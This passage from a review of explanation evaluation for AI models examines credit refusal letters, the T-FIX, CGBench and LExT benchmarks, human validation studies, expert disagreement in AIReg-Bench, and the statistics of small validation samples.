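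The setting therefore gives good grounds for choosing the reference but doesn't determine how to treat interactions. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) identifies a practical difficulty with grouped factors. A high value for revolving credit doesn't show whether the notice should name high use, a high balance or a low limit.

### From tables to text

Credit data are mostly tabular, so a lender can replace the value in one field with the value from an approved applicant. A sentence in a court case has no corresponding sentence in another case, and deleting it may leave broken text, so Nair and colleagues' procedure doesn't transfer directly. The three choices still apply because the framework also covers highlighted words. For the human rights cases, researchers would have to state whether a highlight means that the marked facts were enough for the prediction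 or that the prediction depended on them. They would also need a suitable comparison, perhaps a similar case in which the Court narrowly found no violation.

Text also enters credit decisions when a language model turns importance scores into a letter. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, suggest checking automatically that the letter names only factors the language model was given, states the direction of each correctly, and includes the most important one. They gave a model with 2.7 billion parameters the top four factors, and their directions, for an applicant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The model's text listed age, income and the purpose of the loan as counting against the applicant, although the scores showed that all three lowered the risk. Age was not among the four factors supplied, and the text omitted the loan amount,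 which was by far the largest factor.

This is one case from a very small model, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which every value, direction and rank is correct. But passing such checks shows only that the letter matches the importance scores, which may be unreliable. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the feature ranked first by LIME was ranked eleventh by SHAP.

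Even a true reason may not help the person who receives it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 language models on refusals under written rules, including US rules for food aid, public housing and student aid. One family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B's explanation included only the assets, so a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be refused again.

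An explanation passes Arunkumar V's recourse validity test if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. Fixed rules made the decisions, so the test measures usefulness rather than faithfulness to a language model. When several reasons applied, whether an explanation cited a true one had almost no relation to whether it passed (AUROC 0.49). Three model judges rated 84 to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but those ratings barely separated passes from failures. When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best, GPT-6 Luna, reached an AUROC of 0.97 and the weakest 0.67.

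The pass rate is optimistic because it credits any change to the cited facts, including changes the explanation never suggests. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, 37 to 95% of their explanations passed, but the advice as written worked in only 8 to 56%.

A credit score often works differently from these rules because its points add up, so improving one factor may be enough. But a lender that also applies fixed cut-offs could send a notice that is accurate but unhelpful in the same way. Asking for every reason raised the pass rate of all 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time. However, if an applicant was refused for many separate reasons, listing them all conflicts with the CFPB's advice that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

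## Benchmarks for medicine and science

Benchmarks in medicine and science take their standard from specialists, because no rule comparable to US credit law, which states what a lender's reasons must describe, settles which reasons should satisfy a doctor or an astronomer. T-FIX, which Havaldar and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in 2026, uses lists of criteria to measure expert alignment.

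### From criteria to a score

The researchers worked with ten specialists: five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology. For each of seven tasks, they agreed on a list of between 6 and 19 criteria. One of the nine for sepsis is that patients aged 65 or over are much more susceptible to it. A language model, usually GPT-5-mini, then scores each explanation in four stages:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims and merge any that repeat the same point.
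2. Set aside claims that the input does not support or that do not help explain the answer.
3. Group the remaining claims by criterion, and label each group's match with its criterion as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).
4. Give each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, then average over all the claims. Claims set aside in stage 2 count as 0, as do claims that fit no criterion.

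An early version scored claims one at a time, in steps of 0.1. The specialists pointed out that some criteria need several facts together, and it was unclear how a claim scoring 0.4 differed from one scoring 0.6.

Suppose a 71-year-old arrives at an emergency department with a temperature of 38.9°C, a heart rate of 118 and high blood lactate. A model predicts a high risk of sepsis and gives this explanation: "The patient has a temperature of 38.9°C and a heart rate of 118. Advanced age adds to the risk. The patient also appears visibly distressed." One criterion is having at least two signs from SIRS, a standard list that includes a temperature above 38°C and a heart rate above 90.

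| Claim | Related criterion | Match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 38.9°C | Two or more SIRS signs | Complete, with the heart rate | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118 | Two or more SIRS signs | Complete, with the temperature | 1 |
| Advanced age adds to the risk | Age 65 or over | Partial, because it gives no age | 0.5 |
| The patient appears distressed | None | Set aside, because the record does not mention it | 0 |

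The explanation scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. The heart rate also relates to a second criterion, the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. The explanation gives no blood pressure, so that match would be partial at best, but the claim keeps its higher score of 1. Havaldar and colleagues prove that taking the highest score is the only rule that meets four conditions. Two of these conditions nearly amount to the rule itself, since they require that weaker matches never reduce a claim's credit and that no claim scores above its best match.

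If the model had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 1. Both versions omit the lactate level, which has its own criterion, but the omission doesn't lower the score. The score is the share of claims that match the criteria, much like precision for highlighted words, and there is no measure like recall for how many of the criteria the claims cover. Models are told to write three to five sentences, which at least prevents them from submitting a single safe claim.

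### Seven tasks

Each of the seven tasks has 100 examples. Havaldar and colleagues tested six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with four prompts each. The last column gives the lowest and highest average scores among the 24 combinations of model and prompt.

| Task | Input | Answer | Criteria | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass maps | Image showing how matter is spread in a simulated universe | Two cosmological quantities | 6 | 0.63 to 0.91 |
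| Supernova | Plot of an object's brightness over time | One of 14 types of object | 7 | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| Politeness | Message between Wikipedia editors | Rating from 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
| Emotion | Reddit comment | One of 28 labels | 18 | 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Gallbladder surgery | Image from inside the abdomen | Safe and unsafe areas to cut | 9 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Cardiac arrest | Plot of the heart's electrical activity, with patient details | Yes or no | 10 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
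| Sepsis | Timed list of measurements and drugs | Yes or no | 9 | 0.30 to 0.56 |

In T-FIX, only the politeness and emotion tasks use ordinary language as input. The sepsis records are given as text but consist of names and numbers, and the other four tasks rely on images. So although T-FIX evaluates written explanations, only part of it tests how models explain their reading of a text.

More elaborate prompts did not reliably help. "Socratic" prompting, in which the model is told to question itself and express its uncertainties, lowered the scores of all six models on both psychology tasks. GPT-5.2's score on emotion fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The reasoning may not have been worse, because a sentence that raises a doubt is unlikely to match a criterion and so lowers the average, even if a specialist would have had the same doubt.

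### Why the medical scores are low

Medical scores ran from 0.22 to 0.77. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that these tasks are harder because models must combine several pieces of clinical evidence. The wording of the criteria may also lower the scores. All nine sepsis criteria describe signs of high risk, but half of the 100 patients are not high-risk cases. A model that correctly answers "no" will probably cite a normal temperature and heart rate, and the scoring rules give those claims a 0 because they contradict the criteria. In one published example, a claim about a raised platelet count gets no credit because the criterion concerns low counts.

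In the criteria for mass maps, many dense peaks indicate a high value of one quantity and a smooth map indicates a low one, so a model can earn credit whichever answer it gives. Comparing the sepsis scores for "yes" and "no" predictions would show how much of the gap comes from the list.

The correct answers don't always fit the criteria either. The researchers labelled a patient as high-risk only if there was evidence of infection, a sign of organ dysfunction and a temperature of at least 38°C. The label therefore required fever, but an explanation that cites only fever gets half credit because the SIRS criterion requires two signs. In the cardiac task, "yes" means that at least three of four vital signs, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, went outside set limits within a two-minute window, not that the patient's heart stopped. Most of the criteria describe electrical patterns or illnesses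 that precede cardiac arrest, so a model could reason like a cardiologist about the risk of an arrest and still predict this label badly.

### Expert-like explanations of wrong answers

Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between expert alignment and accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 3.6% of the astronomical objects correctly with the basic prompt, below the 7% expected from guessing among 14 types, but its explanations scored 0.63 for expert alignment. On the cardiac task, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest alignment score of all, 0.68, but was right only 45% of the time.

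These cases show that a model can write an expert-like explanation for a wrong answer. They don't establish the researchers' stronger claim that alignment and accuracy are "orthogonal". With 100 examples, the study had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.20. Some models' accuracy was also close to chance. On sepsis, where half the answers are "yes", accuracy with the basic prompt ranged from 59% to 65%. When so many correct answers are lucky guesses, even good explanations will often accompany wrong answers, which would weaken any real relationship.

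The score also doesn't depend on whether the model used the evidence it cites. A model that predicts sepsis whenever a doctor has ordered a blood culture could still get full marks for mentioning the temperature and heart rate. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that a poorly aligned explanation may reveal reliance on spurious features, but this inference holds only if the explanation is faithful, which T-FIX does not test. Developers could check by changing the temperature in the record to a normal value and seeing whether the prediction changes. Without this kind of check, training a model to raise its score may only teach it to mention the criteria.

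### How much the specialists checked

OpenAI's o3 model, working as a research assistant that searches the literature, drafted the criteria. The specialists then removed wrong or irrelevant ones, added missing ones and refined the list over at least two rounds. They left about 90% of the draft unchanged.

This could mean that the draft was good. Several sepsis criteria are established clinical scores with published thresholds, and a specialist starting from nothing would probably list many of the same ones. It could also reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a given starting point. Reviewers can spot a false statement more easily than a missing one, so anchoring is more likely to have caused omissions than errors. The final cardiac list contains qualifications that read like a specialist's corrections, such as a warning that a common change in the heart's electrical trace rarely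 leads to an arrest. But the 90% figure is consistent with both explanations. To test them, a second group could write criteria without seeing the draft, or the researchers could plant a few wrong criteria and count how many the specialists remove.

The instructions make specialist review optional for new fields. A user who skips it will measure agreement with a language model's summary of the literature.

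The researchers also checked the scoring pipeline on 35 explanations, five for each task. Two annotators judged each of the pipeline's outputs as right, partly right or wrong. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the specialists, who also co-wrote the paper.

| Step | Items | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 explanations | 94% | 0.72 |
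| Filtering and grouping | 295 claims | 87% | 0.40 |
| Scoring against criteria | 211 claims | 92% | 0.41 |

The accuracy figures are high, but the kappas for the last two steps are much less impressive. If two annotators each approved 90% of the outputs, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.41 would mean that they agreed about 89% of the time. They would approve most of the same outputs but often disagree about which ones were mistakes. Kappa was lowest for sepsis, at 0.35, based on five explanations. The annotators also judged labels the pipeline had already assigned, so those labels could have influenced their judgments here too. Labelling the claims independently would have been a harder test.

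In separate interviews, the specialists looked at 10 to 20 explanations per task and agreed with most of the scores. However, the sepsis specialists objected to signs being scored in isolation and pointed out that a risk factor is not a diagnostic criterion. In the cardiac task, the specialists found a 30-year-old described as being of "advanced age". The researchers used interview feedback to improve the medical prompts, so the specialists' agreement partly reflects their own corrections.

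The choice of scoring model also affects the rankings. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2 came last of the six models when GPT-5-mini was the scorer (0.54), but first when the open model Qwen2.5-VL was (0.69). Havaldar and colleagues describe the rankings as largely consistent across three scorers, which is fair for the bottom of the mass-map ranking but not for GPT-5.2's place on gallbladder surgery.

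### Criteria for a task or a rubric for each case

Once the list of sepsis criteria exists, T-FIX can score an explanation for any new patient without more work from specialists. Havaldar and colleagues contrast this with benchmarks such as OpenAI's HealthBench, in which specialists write a separate rubric for each example, so every new example needs a new rubric.

A rubric written for one case can penalise omissions. For the 71-year-old with high lactate, a doctor could write "mentions the lactate level", and the explanation above would lose a point. T-FIX cannot penalise this omission because its list covers every patient and does not specify which criteria apply to this one. Most of the sepsis criteria are numerical thresholds, so a possible compromise is to have a program check which thresholds a patient's record meets and count how many of those the explanation mentions. This would be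 much harder for politeness, where somebody has to judge whether "we" expresses solidarity or just refers to an institution.

### Matching the explanations of genetics curators

A third option is to collect explanations that specialists have already written for their work. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) uses 2,680 of them from ClinGen, a US government-funded resource on genetics. ClinGen's curators read scientific papers to decide whether a genetic variant or gene causes a disease. They record their conclusions in a fixed format and explain the evidence behind them.

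The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model reads a paper about a variant and chooses an evidence code. For example, the code BS3 means that well-established laboratory studies show no damage to the protein. In the second, the model gets a code and decides whether the paper meets the code's conditions. In the third, the model extracts every piece of experimental evidence linking a gene to a disease, explains each one and rates its strength.

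The eight models, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, are now old, and their results were poor. When the models were given no worked examples, GPT-4o had the best F1 score on the second task, 0.634. But about 43% of the correct answers were "met", so a program that always answered "met" would have an F1 score of 0.605.

A model judge compares explanations by deciding whether the tested model and the curator refer to the same evidence and draw the same conclusion from it. Queen and colleagues ran this comparison on the first task, and only in cases where the tested model had chosen a correct code. The table shows how often the judge found a match.

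| Model | No examples in the prompt | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama 4 | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| o4-mini | 65.7% | 68.3% |

By this measure, models often reached the right code with a different explanation from the curator's. The researchers conclude that models frequently hallucinate or misinterpret results even when they classify the evidence correctly. That conclusion goes beyond the test, which measures agreement with curators. As the researchers say elsewhere, a model's alternative reading might be valid, and the judge can't check this because it isn't given the scientific paper. The models received only the main text, although much of the evidence about variants is in supplementary files, so a curator may have relied on a table that the model didn't have.

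The judge is also too lenient. Queen and colleagues checked it against a manual review of 40 explanations, done with the help of a medical trainee. The judge accepted every true match, but also 55% of the pairs that did not match. At that rate, a model whose explanations never matched would still score 55%. GPT-4o's score of 48.6% is lower than that, so the error rate in this small sample can't hold for the whole set. If it did hold for GPT-4o's 70.4%, only about 34% of its explanations would really match. The improvement from adding examples is also uncertain because the examples contained curators' explanations, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have learned to imitate their style.

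Another experiment of theirs raises doubts about faithfulness. To test for memorised answers, they replaced each paper with its catalogue number, and then with the number of a random paper. The table gives precision for the exact code and for the broad question of whether the evidence points towards harm.

| Model and question | Full paper | Its number only | A random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful or benign | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
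| o4-mini, harmful or benign | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, exact code | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| o4-mini, exact code | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The models needed the paper to choose the exact code, but o4-mini answered the broader question better without it. Its training data may have covered the variant, or it may have defaulted to the more common answer. Given the paper, it could still reach its answer in either of these ways and then find a passage to support it. Its explanation might then match the curator's perfectly without describing how it reached the answer.

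The third task has the same problem as benchmarks with incomplete human highlights. Curators recorded an average of 1.3 pieces of evidence per paper, while the four models tested extracted 2.3 to 3.4. Some of the extra items are probably wrong, and others may be sound evidence that the curators didn't need, but both count as errors.

### What one trust score conceals

T-FIX and CGBench leave faithfulness out. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, try to include it by combining it with plausibility in a single "trustworthiness" score:

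trust = 2 × plausibility × faithfulness / (plausibility + faithfulness)

This formula, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two values. Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness measures similarity to an expert's explanation, adjusted for shared medical terms, and consistency is measured across repeated and reworded questions. Faithfulness is supposed to average the three tests described earlier, which involve answerable questions, a reversed explanation and hidden keywords. The researchers applied the score to six small models on two sets of medical questions, QPain, about pain treatment, and PubMedQA, about biomedical research. The table shows the QPain results, and its last column is recalculated from the published scores for each test.

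| Model | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Trust, as published | Trust with all three faithfulness tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Shailya and colleagues report that general models tended to beat those trained on medical text. Llama 3 beat its medical version, MMed-Llama 3, on both QPain and PubMedQA, though only by 0.53 to 0.52 on PubMedQA. Gemma scored highest on PubMedQA, at 0.69, but well below MMed-Llama 3 on QPain.

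The trust score formula treats plausibility and faithfulness alike. BioMistral's plausibility of 0.77 and faithfulness of 0.24 give a trust score of 0.36, and swapping the two values would give the same score. BioMistral's actual values describe convincing explanations that misrepresent the model, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered potentially the most dangerous case. If the values were swapped, the explanations would be accurate but unconvincing, and a developer could still use them to find faults.

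Plausibility also varies too little to affect the ranking much. The consistency score is 1 minus the variance in an explanation's similarity to the expert's. In one example, a model's similarity falls from 0.87 on its first attempt to 0.32 on its fifth, which is nonsense. Those two attempts alone would give a consistency of about 0.93. Every model scored at least 0.96, so consistency adds almost half a point to each model's plausibility. A model that returned the same blank text every time would have a plausibility of at least 0.5. As a result, the trust ranking is the same as the faithfulness ranking on PubMedQA and differs on QPain only in the order of Gemma and BioMistral, which are almost tied.

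The published faithfulness scores don't match their definition. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they equal the average of two tests and leave out the one with answerable questions. The exception is Meditron on QPain, whose score of 0.19 matches neither the two-test nor the three-test average. With all three tests included, Meditron rises from last place to third.

Meditron would not deserve its higher place. It scored 0.59 on the hidden-keyword test, which gives credit for reporting that there is too little information, and Shailya and colleagues attribute this score to its habit of replying "Unknown" by default. On the reversed-explanation test it scored only 0.08, by far the lowest of the six models. Llama 3's lead also depends heavily on its hidden-keyword score of 0.76, since it came only fourth on reversed explanations. It may have noticed the missing information,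 or it may also say "Unknown" too readily, but readers would have no reason to consider this if they saw only the trust score of 0.66.

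## Validating benchmark scores against human judgement

A benchmark builder who labels a score "quality" or "trust" needs evidence that it measures quality or trust. To validate the score, the builder usually asks people to judge a sample of explanations that the benchmark has already scored, then checks how well their judgements agree with the scores. This validation supports only claims about the question that the people answered.

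### Four questions people can answer

Researchers ask participants at least four different things. The table shows how each applies to the film-review classifier that responds only to "movie". One explanation highlights that word, and the other highlights the three adjectives.

| Question | What participants do | "movie" highlighted | Adjectives highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this match your reasons? | Mark their own evidence | No overlap | Full overlap |
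| Is it convincing? | Rate the explanation | Low rating | High rating |
| Can you predict the model? | Guess the label after "movie" becomes "film" | Probably right | Probably wrong |
| Does it help you decide? | Decide whether to use the classifier | Reject it, correctly | Accept it, wrongly |

A score that correlates with human results on matching or persuasiveness would be higher for the adjectives, while one that correlates with human results on prediction or decisions would be higher for "movie".

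Experiments have found milder versions of this conflict. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied ten systems from the public ranking for HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The ranking scores each system's chosen facts by their overlap with human-marked ones, but these scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) found that a free-text explanation's similarity to a reference explanation was a poor indicator of whether it helped people answer the question.

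Ratings are not a dependable substitute for a prediction test either. In Hase and Bansal's study, an increase in a film-review explanation's rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in participants' chance of predicting the model correctly. The study therefore did not validate ratings, though the interval does not rule out a modest link. Stronger evidence against relying on ratings comes from a decision-making experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, described by Schuff and colleagues. Participants preferred one of two decision aids and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other.

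People who can accurately predict a model's outputs may still make bad decisions when using it. A doctor who can predict every answer a sepsis model will give, for example, still needs to know which answers are wrong.

### Why readers cannot certify faithfulness

None of the four questions is about whether an explanation is faithful, and adding a fifth question about faithfulness would not help. Two systems can give the same explanation when it is true of only one of them, as with the film-review classifiers that wrote identical chains of thought. Readers then have no reason to rate the two explanations differently, as Schuff and colleagues also point out.

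Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a chain of thought influenced a later one. They took chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B on school maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence with random word choice turned off. A deleted sentence counted as influential if the later sentence's meaning changed. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, picking the one influential sentence out of four each time. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%.

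One question asked what had influenced the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options included a sentence stating that each sprint is 60 m, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." This example also shows a limit of the test, because the model could recover the sprint length from the original problem after a deletion, while removing the filler may only have changed what the model wrote next. The result shows that readers can't reliably trace how one sentence led to another, even when they see what the model wrote after the deletion, but it doesn't show that they misjudge what determined the final answer.

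Agreement between participants did not reliably indicate the correct answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was correct on only ten.

### High ratings without better decisions

Lukassen and colleagues asked whether explanations rated highly for quality improve decisions. Their model forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned SHAP importance scores into a short written explanation. In an earlier study, a language model had rated explanations produced this way 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then acted as lay readers in five experiments, making 2,730 judgements. The table splits the fifth experiment into two rows.

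| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Confidence without, out of 5 | Confidence with, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same, with a placebo as a control | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how changed data will move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Judge the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
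| Accept a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Reject a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The placebo was an explanation of a different week. With it, accuracy was 45.8% and confidence was 3.90, both close to the results with the right explanation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content.

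None of the gains in accuracy was statistically significant, but the results don't rule out useful gains. In the fourth experiment, the 95% interval runs from a 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer to more than a fourfold rise. The first two experiments apparently share a task and one condition, in which the reader sees all the data and the right explanation. Accuracy in that condition was 39.2% in one experiment and 47.9% in the other, a bigger difference than the explanations made in any of the first four experiments. The task also seems to have been too hard. The errors fell into four size bands, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 48.3% of the time, slightly better than every result in the first two experiments.

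The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Only the second experiment found a significant rise in confidence due to the explanation itself, and that rise was 0.14 points. The placebo's effect was just short of significance.

The clearest result is that explanations halved the share of corrupted forecasts that readers rejected. With explanations, readers also rejected fewer normal forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%. Their d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a judge separates two kinds of case regardless of how readily the judge rejects them, was about 1.1 with and without explanations. The explanations therefore seem to have made readers more willing to accept any forecast, but no worse at telling good from bad. This harms a user who relies on rejections to catch failures as much as a loss of that ability would.

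All the explanations came from one high-quality method, so the study doesn't compare higher-rated explanations with lower-rated ones. It shows that a highly rated explanation isn't necessarily useful, at least to a model reader, but it doesn't show that ratings and usefulness are unrelated.

### How far this carries over to people and text

Studies with people have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict incomes and students' results from short tables rather than text. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy, but people followed the prediction more often when they had an explanation, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

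Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used a task closer to ordinary NLP. Their 208 participants saw a claim and a model's verdict on it, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They rated real explanations as more helpful than a control text that only restated the verdict and the model's certainty. With an ordinary explanation, they used 76% of correct verdicts and 39% of wrong ones, compared with 73% and 36% for the control. Chance could easily account for these differences. Participants' confidence didn't change detectably either. Everyone could open the documents behind the verdict, which may have mattered more than the explanation. In the control group, 83% opened all of them, compared with 55 to 57% of those given explanations.

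In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), 124 people classified news articles, and GPT explanations raised their confidence whether or not the model's label matched the reference label. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, the 28 volunteers' confidence also rose much more than their accuracy.

The main counterexample is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, whose answers were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. When the model was wrong, the second group found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the first. The best-rated form of help was also the most useful. Each group had only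 20 people, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, one of which is probably a copying mistake. But a 24-point gap is hard to dismiss. On visual puzzles, by contrast, explanations raised people's confidence but left their accuracy almost unchanged.

So the finding on accuracy doesn't apply to every text task, probably because readers can check some explanations but not others. A logic explanation is an argument about a passage the reader can see, and a gap in the argument can expose a wrong answer. The electricity explanations described which inputs had raised or lowered a forecast, which gives little indication of whether the forecast was right. None of these studies tested this directly by varying how easily people could check explanations for the same task.

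### When experts disagree

Validation treats human judgement as the standard, so benchmark builders have to decide what to do when people disagree. When building *AIReg-Bench*, which tests whether language models can judge compliance with the EU's AI Act, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had to handle disagreement among lawyers and law students. The benchmark scores verdicts instead of explanations, but the lawyers and students also wrote down their reasons.

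A language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, such as one that scores credit applicants. Three of six legal experts read each extract and rated the probability that it complied with one article of the Act, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their chance-corrected agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

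Two experts account for much of the disagreement. One tended to score 0.917 points lower than the others, and another 0.600 points higher. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Removing the people who differ most nearly always raises agreement, so the increase doesn't prove they were wrong. A low scorer may have misunderstood the scale or may have read the law more strictly, and a stricter reading is a legitimate view of a recent law that no court had interpreted. The researchers kept all the ratings.

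The three experts disagreed most over an extract about credit scoring and the article on risk management, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. Their written reasons might show who was right, though the ratings alone can't. If the expert who gave a 1 found a missing safeguard that the others overlooked, the high ratings are errors. If all three discussed the same safeguard and disagreed about whether it was adequate, they hold different views. The researchers also instructed the language model to write a particular breach into many of the extracts, so an expert who missed an obvious planted breach probably made a mistake. Asking the same expert to rate the extract again some weeks later would also help, because a rating that reflects a considered view should be more likely to stay the same than one given by mistake.

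Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation can be good or bad only for a particular kind of user, so if a doctor finds an explanation clear and a patient finds it baffling, both may be right. If two doctors with the same task rate it differently, an error is more likely, though they too may have different standards.

There are three common ways to turn such ratings into a reference, and each treats the credit-scoring extract differently.

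The average rating is 3.67. If the experts share a view and their ratings differ only through random error, the average is a good estimate of that view, with about 42% less random error than a single rating. If they really disagree, 3.67 represents a moderate opinion that none of them holds. Marino and colleagues mostly used the median, which is 5 here. The median limits the effect of a single outlying rating, whether it is a careless mistake or a careful dissent.

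Discussion is the best way to correct an oversight, because the expert who noticed the missing safeguard can point it out. But the group may simply defer to its most senior or stubborn member. Agreement after discussion also doesn't show how reliable the judgements were beforehand, which was a weakness of the expert labels for reasoning traces in FaithCoT-Bench.

Keeping every label preserves both possibilities. A metric that outputs 5 for this extract then agrees with two of the three experts, and the builder can report that no single answer could have agreed with more. However, errors also stay in the reference. For most benchmarks, the safest course is to collect independent ratings with reasons, publish them all, and use discussion only to correct demonstrable mistakes. Anyone who needs a single number can still calculate an average or a median.

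The choice also affects how good a model judge looks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, of 0.863 with the median of three experts' ratings. Although this is higher than the experts' alpha of 0.651, it doesn't show that the model agrees with experts better than they agree with each other, because the two statistics differ and a median is a steadier target than one person's rating. A fairer test would leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the model with the remaining two.

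### The arithmetic of small studies

Suppose a metric and a human rater agree on 80% of explanations. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed agreement and n the number of explanations.

| Explanations | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% |
| 300 | 75% to 85% | 75% to 84% |

The Wilson interval works better than the simple interval for small samples. Ten times as many explanations make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of n. With 30 explanations, the result is compatible with a metric that is wrong anywhere from a tenth to more than a third of the time. Correcting for chance widens the range further. If chance agreement is 50%, the simple interval for 30 explanations becomes a kappa of 0.31 to 0.89.

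By the same calculation, the majority's 10 correct answers out of 25 in Levy and colleagues' test give a Wilson interval of 23 to 59%. This includes the 25% expected from guessing, so the result is hard to interpret.

*XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two metrics for explanations of forecasts on 20 examples. People drew their own forecasts with and without an explanation, and the kappa between the metrics' verdicts and whether the explanation had helped was 0.42. The paper describes the metrics as validated, but if the examples were evenly split between useful and useless, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.82, which is compatible with almost no agreement. The researchers had also selected only examples on which the two metrics agreed, and these were probably easier than average.

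More raters can't fully make up for too few explanations. If ten people each judge the same 30 explanations, the study has 300 judgements, but judgements of the same explanation tend to be alike. A common correction is

effective sample = judgements / (1 + (raters per explanation − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two people's judgements of the same explanation. With r at 0.5, the 300 judgements are worth about 55 independent ones. Hase and Bansal allowed for repeated people and repeated items in their analysis. Despite collecting 2,166 responses, they could estimate the effect of each explanation method on text or tables only to within about 9 to 13 points.

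### Right about systems, wrong about explanations

A metric can rank systems correctly and still be useless for judging a single explanation. In this invented example, three systems each produce three explanations, which the metric and human raters both score from 1 to 7.

| System | Metric's scores | Human ratings of the same explanations | Both averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
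| B | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 |

The averages match perfectly, so the metric has a system-level correlation of 1. Within each system, it ranks the explanations in the reverse of the human order. Pooling all nine explanations doesn't reveal the problem, because the correlation is still 0.60. This could happen if the metric rewards length, the better systems write longer explanations, and people prefer the shorter explanations from each system.

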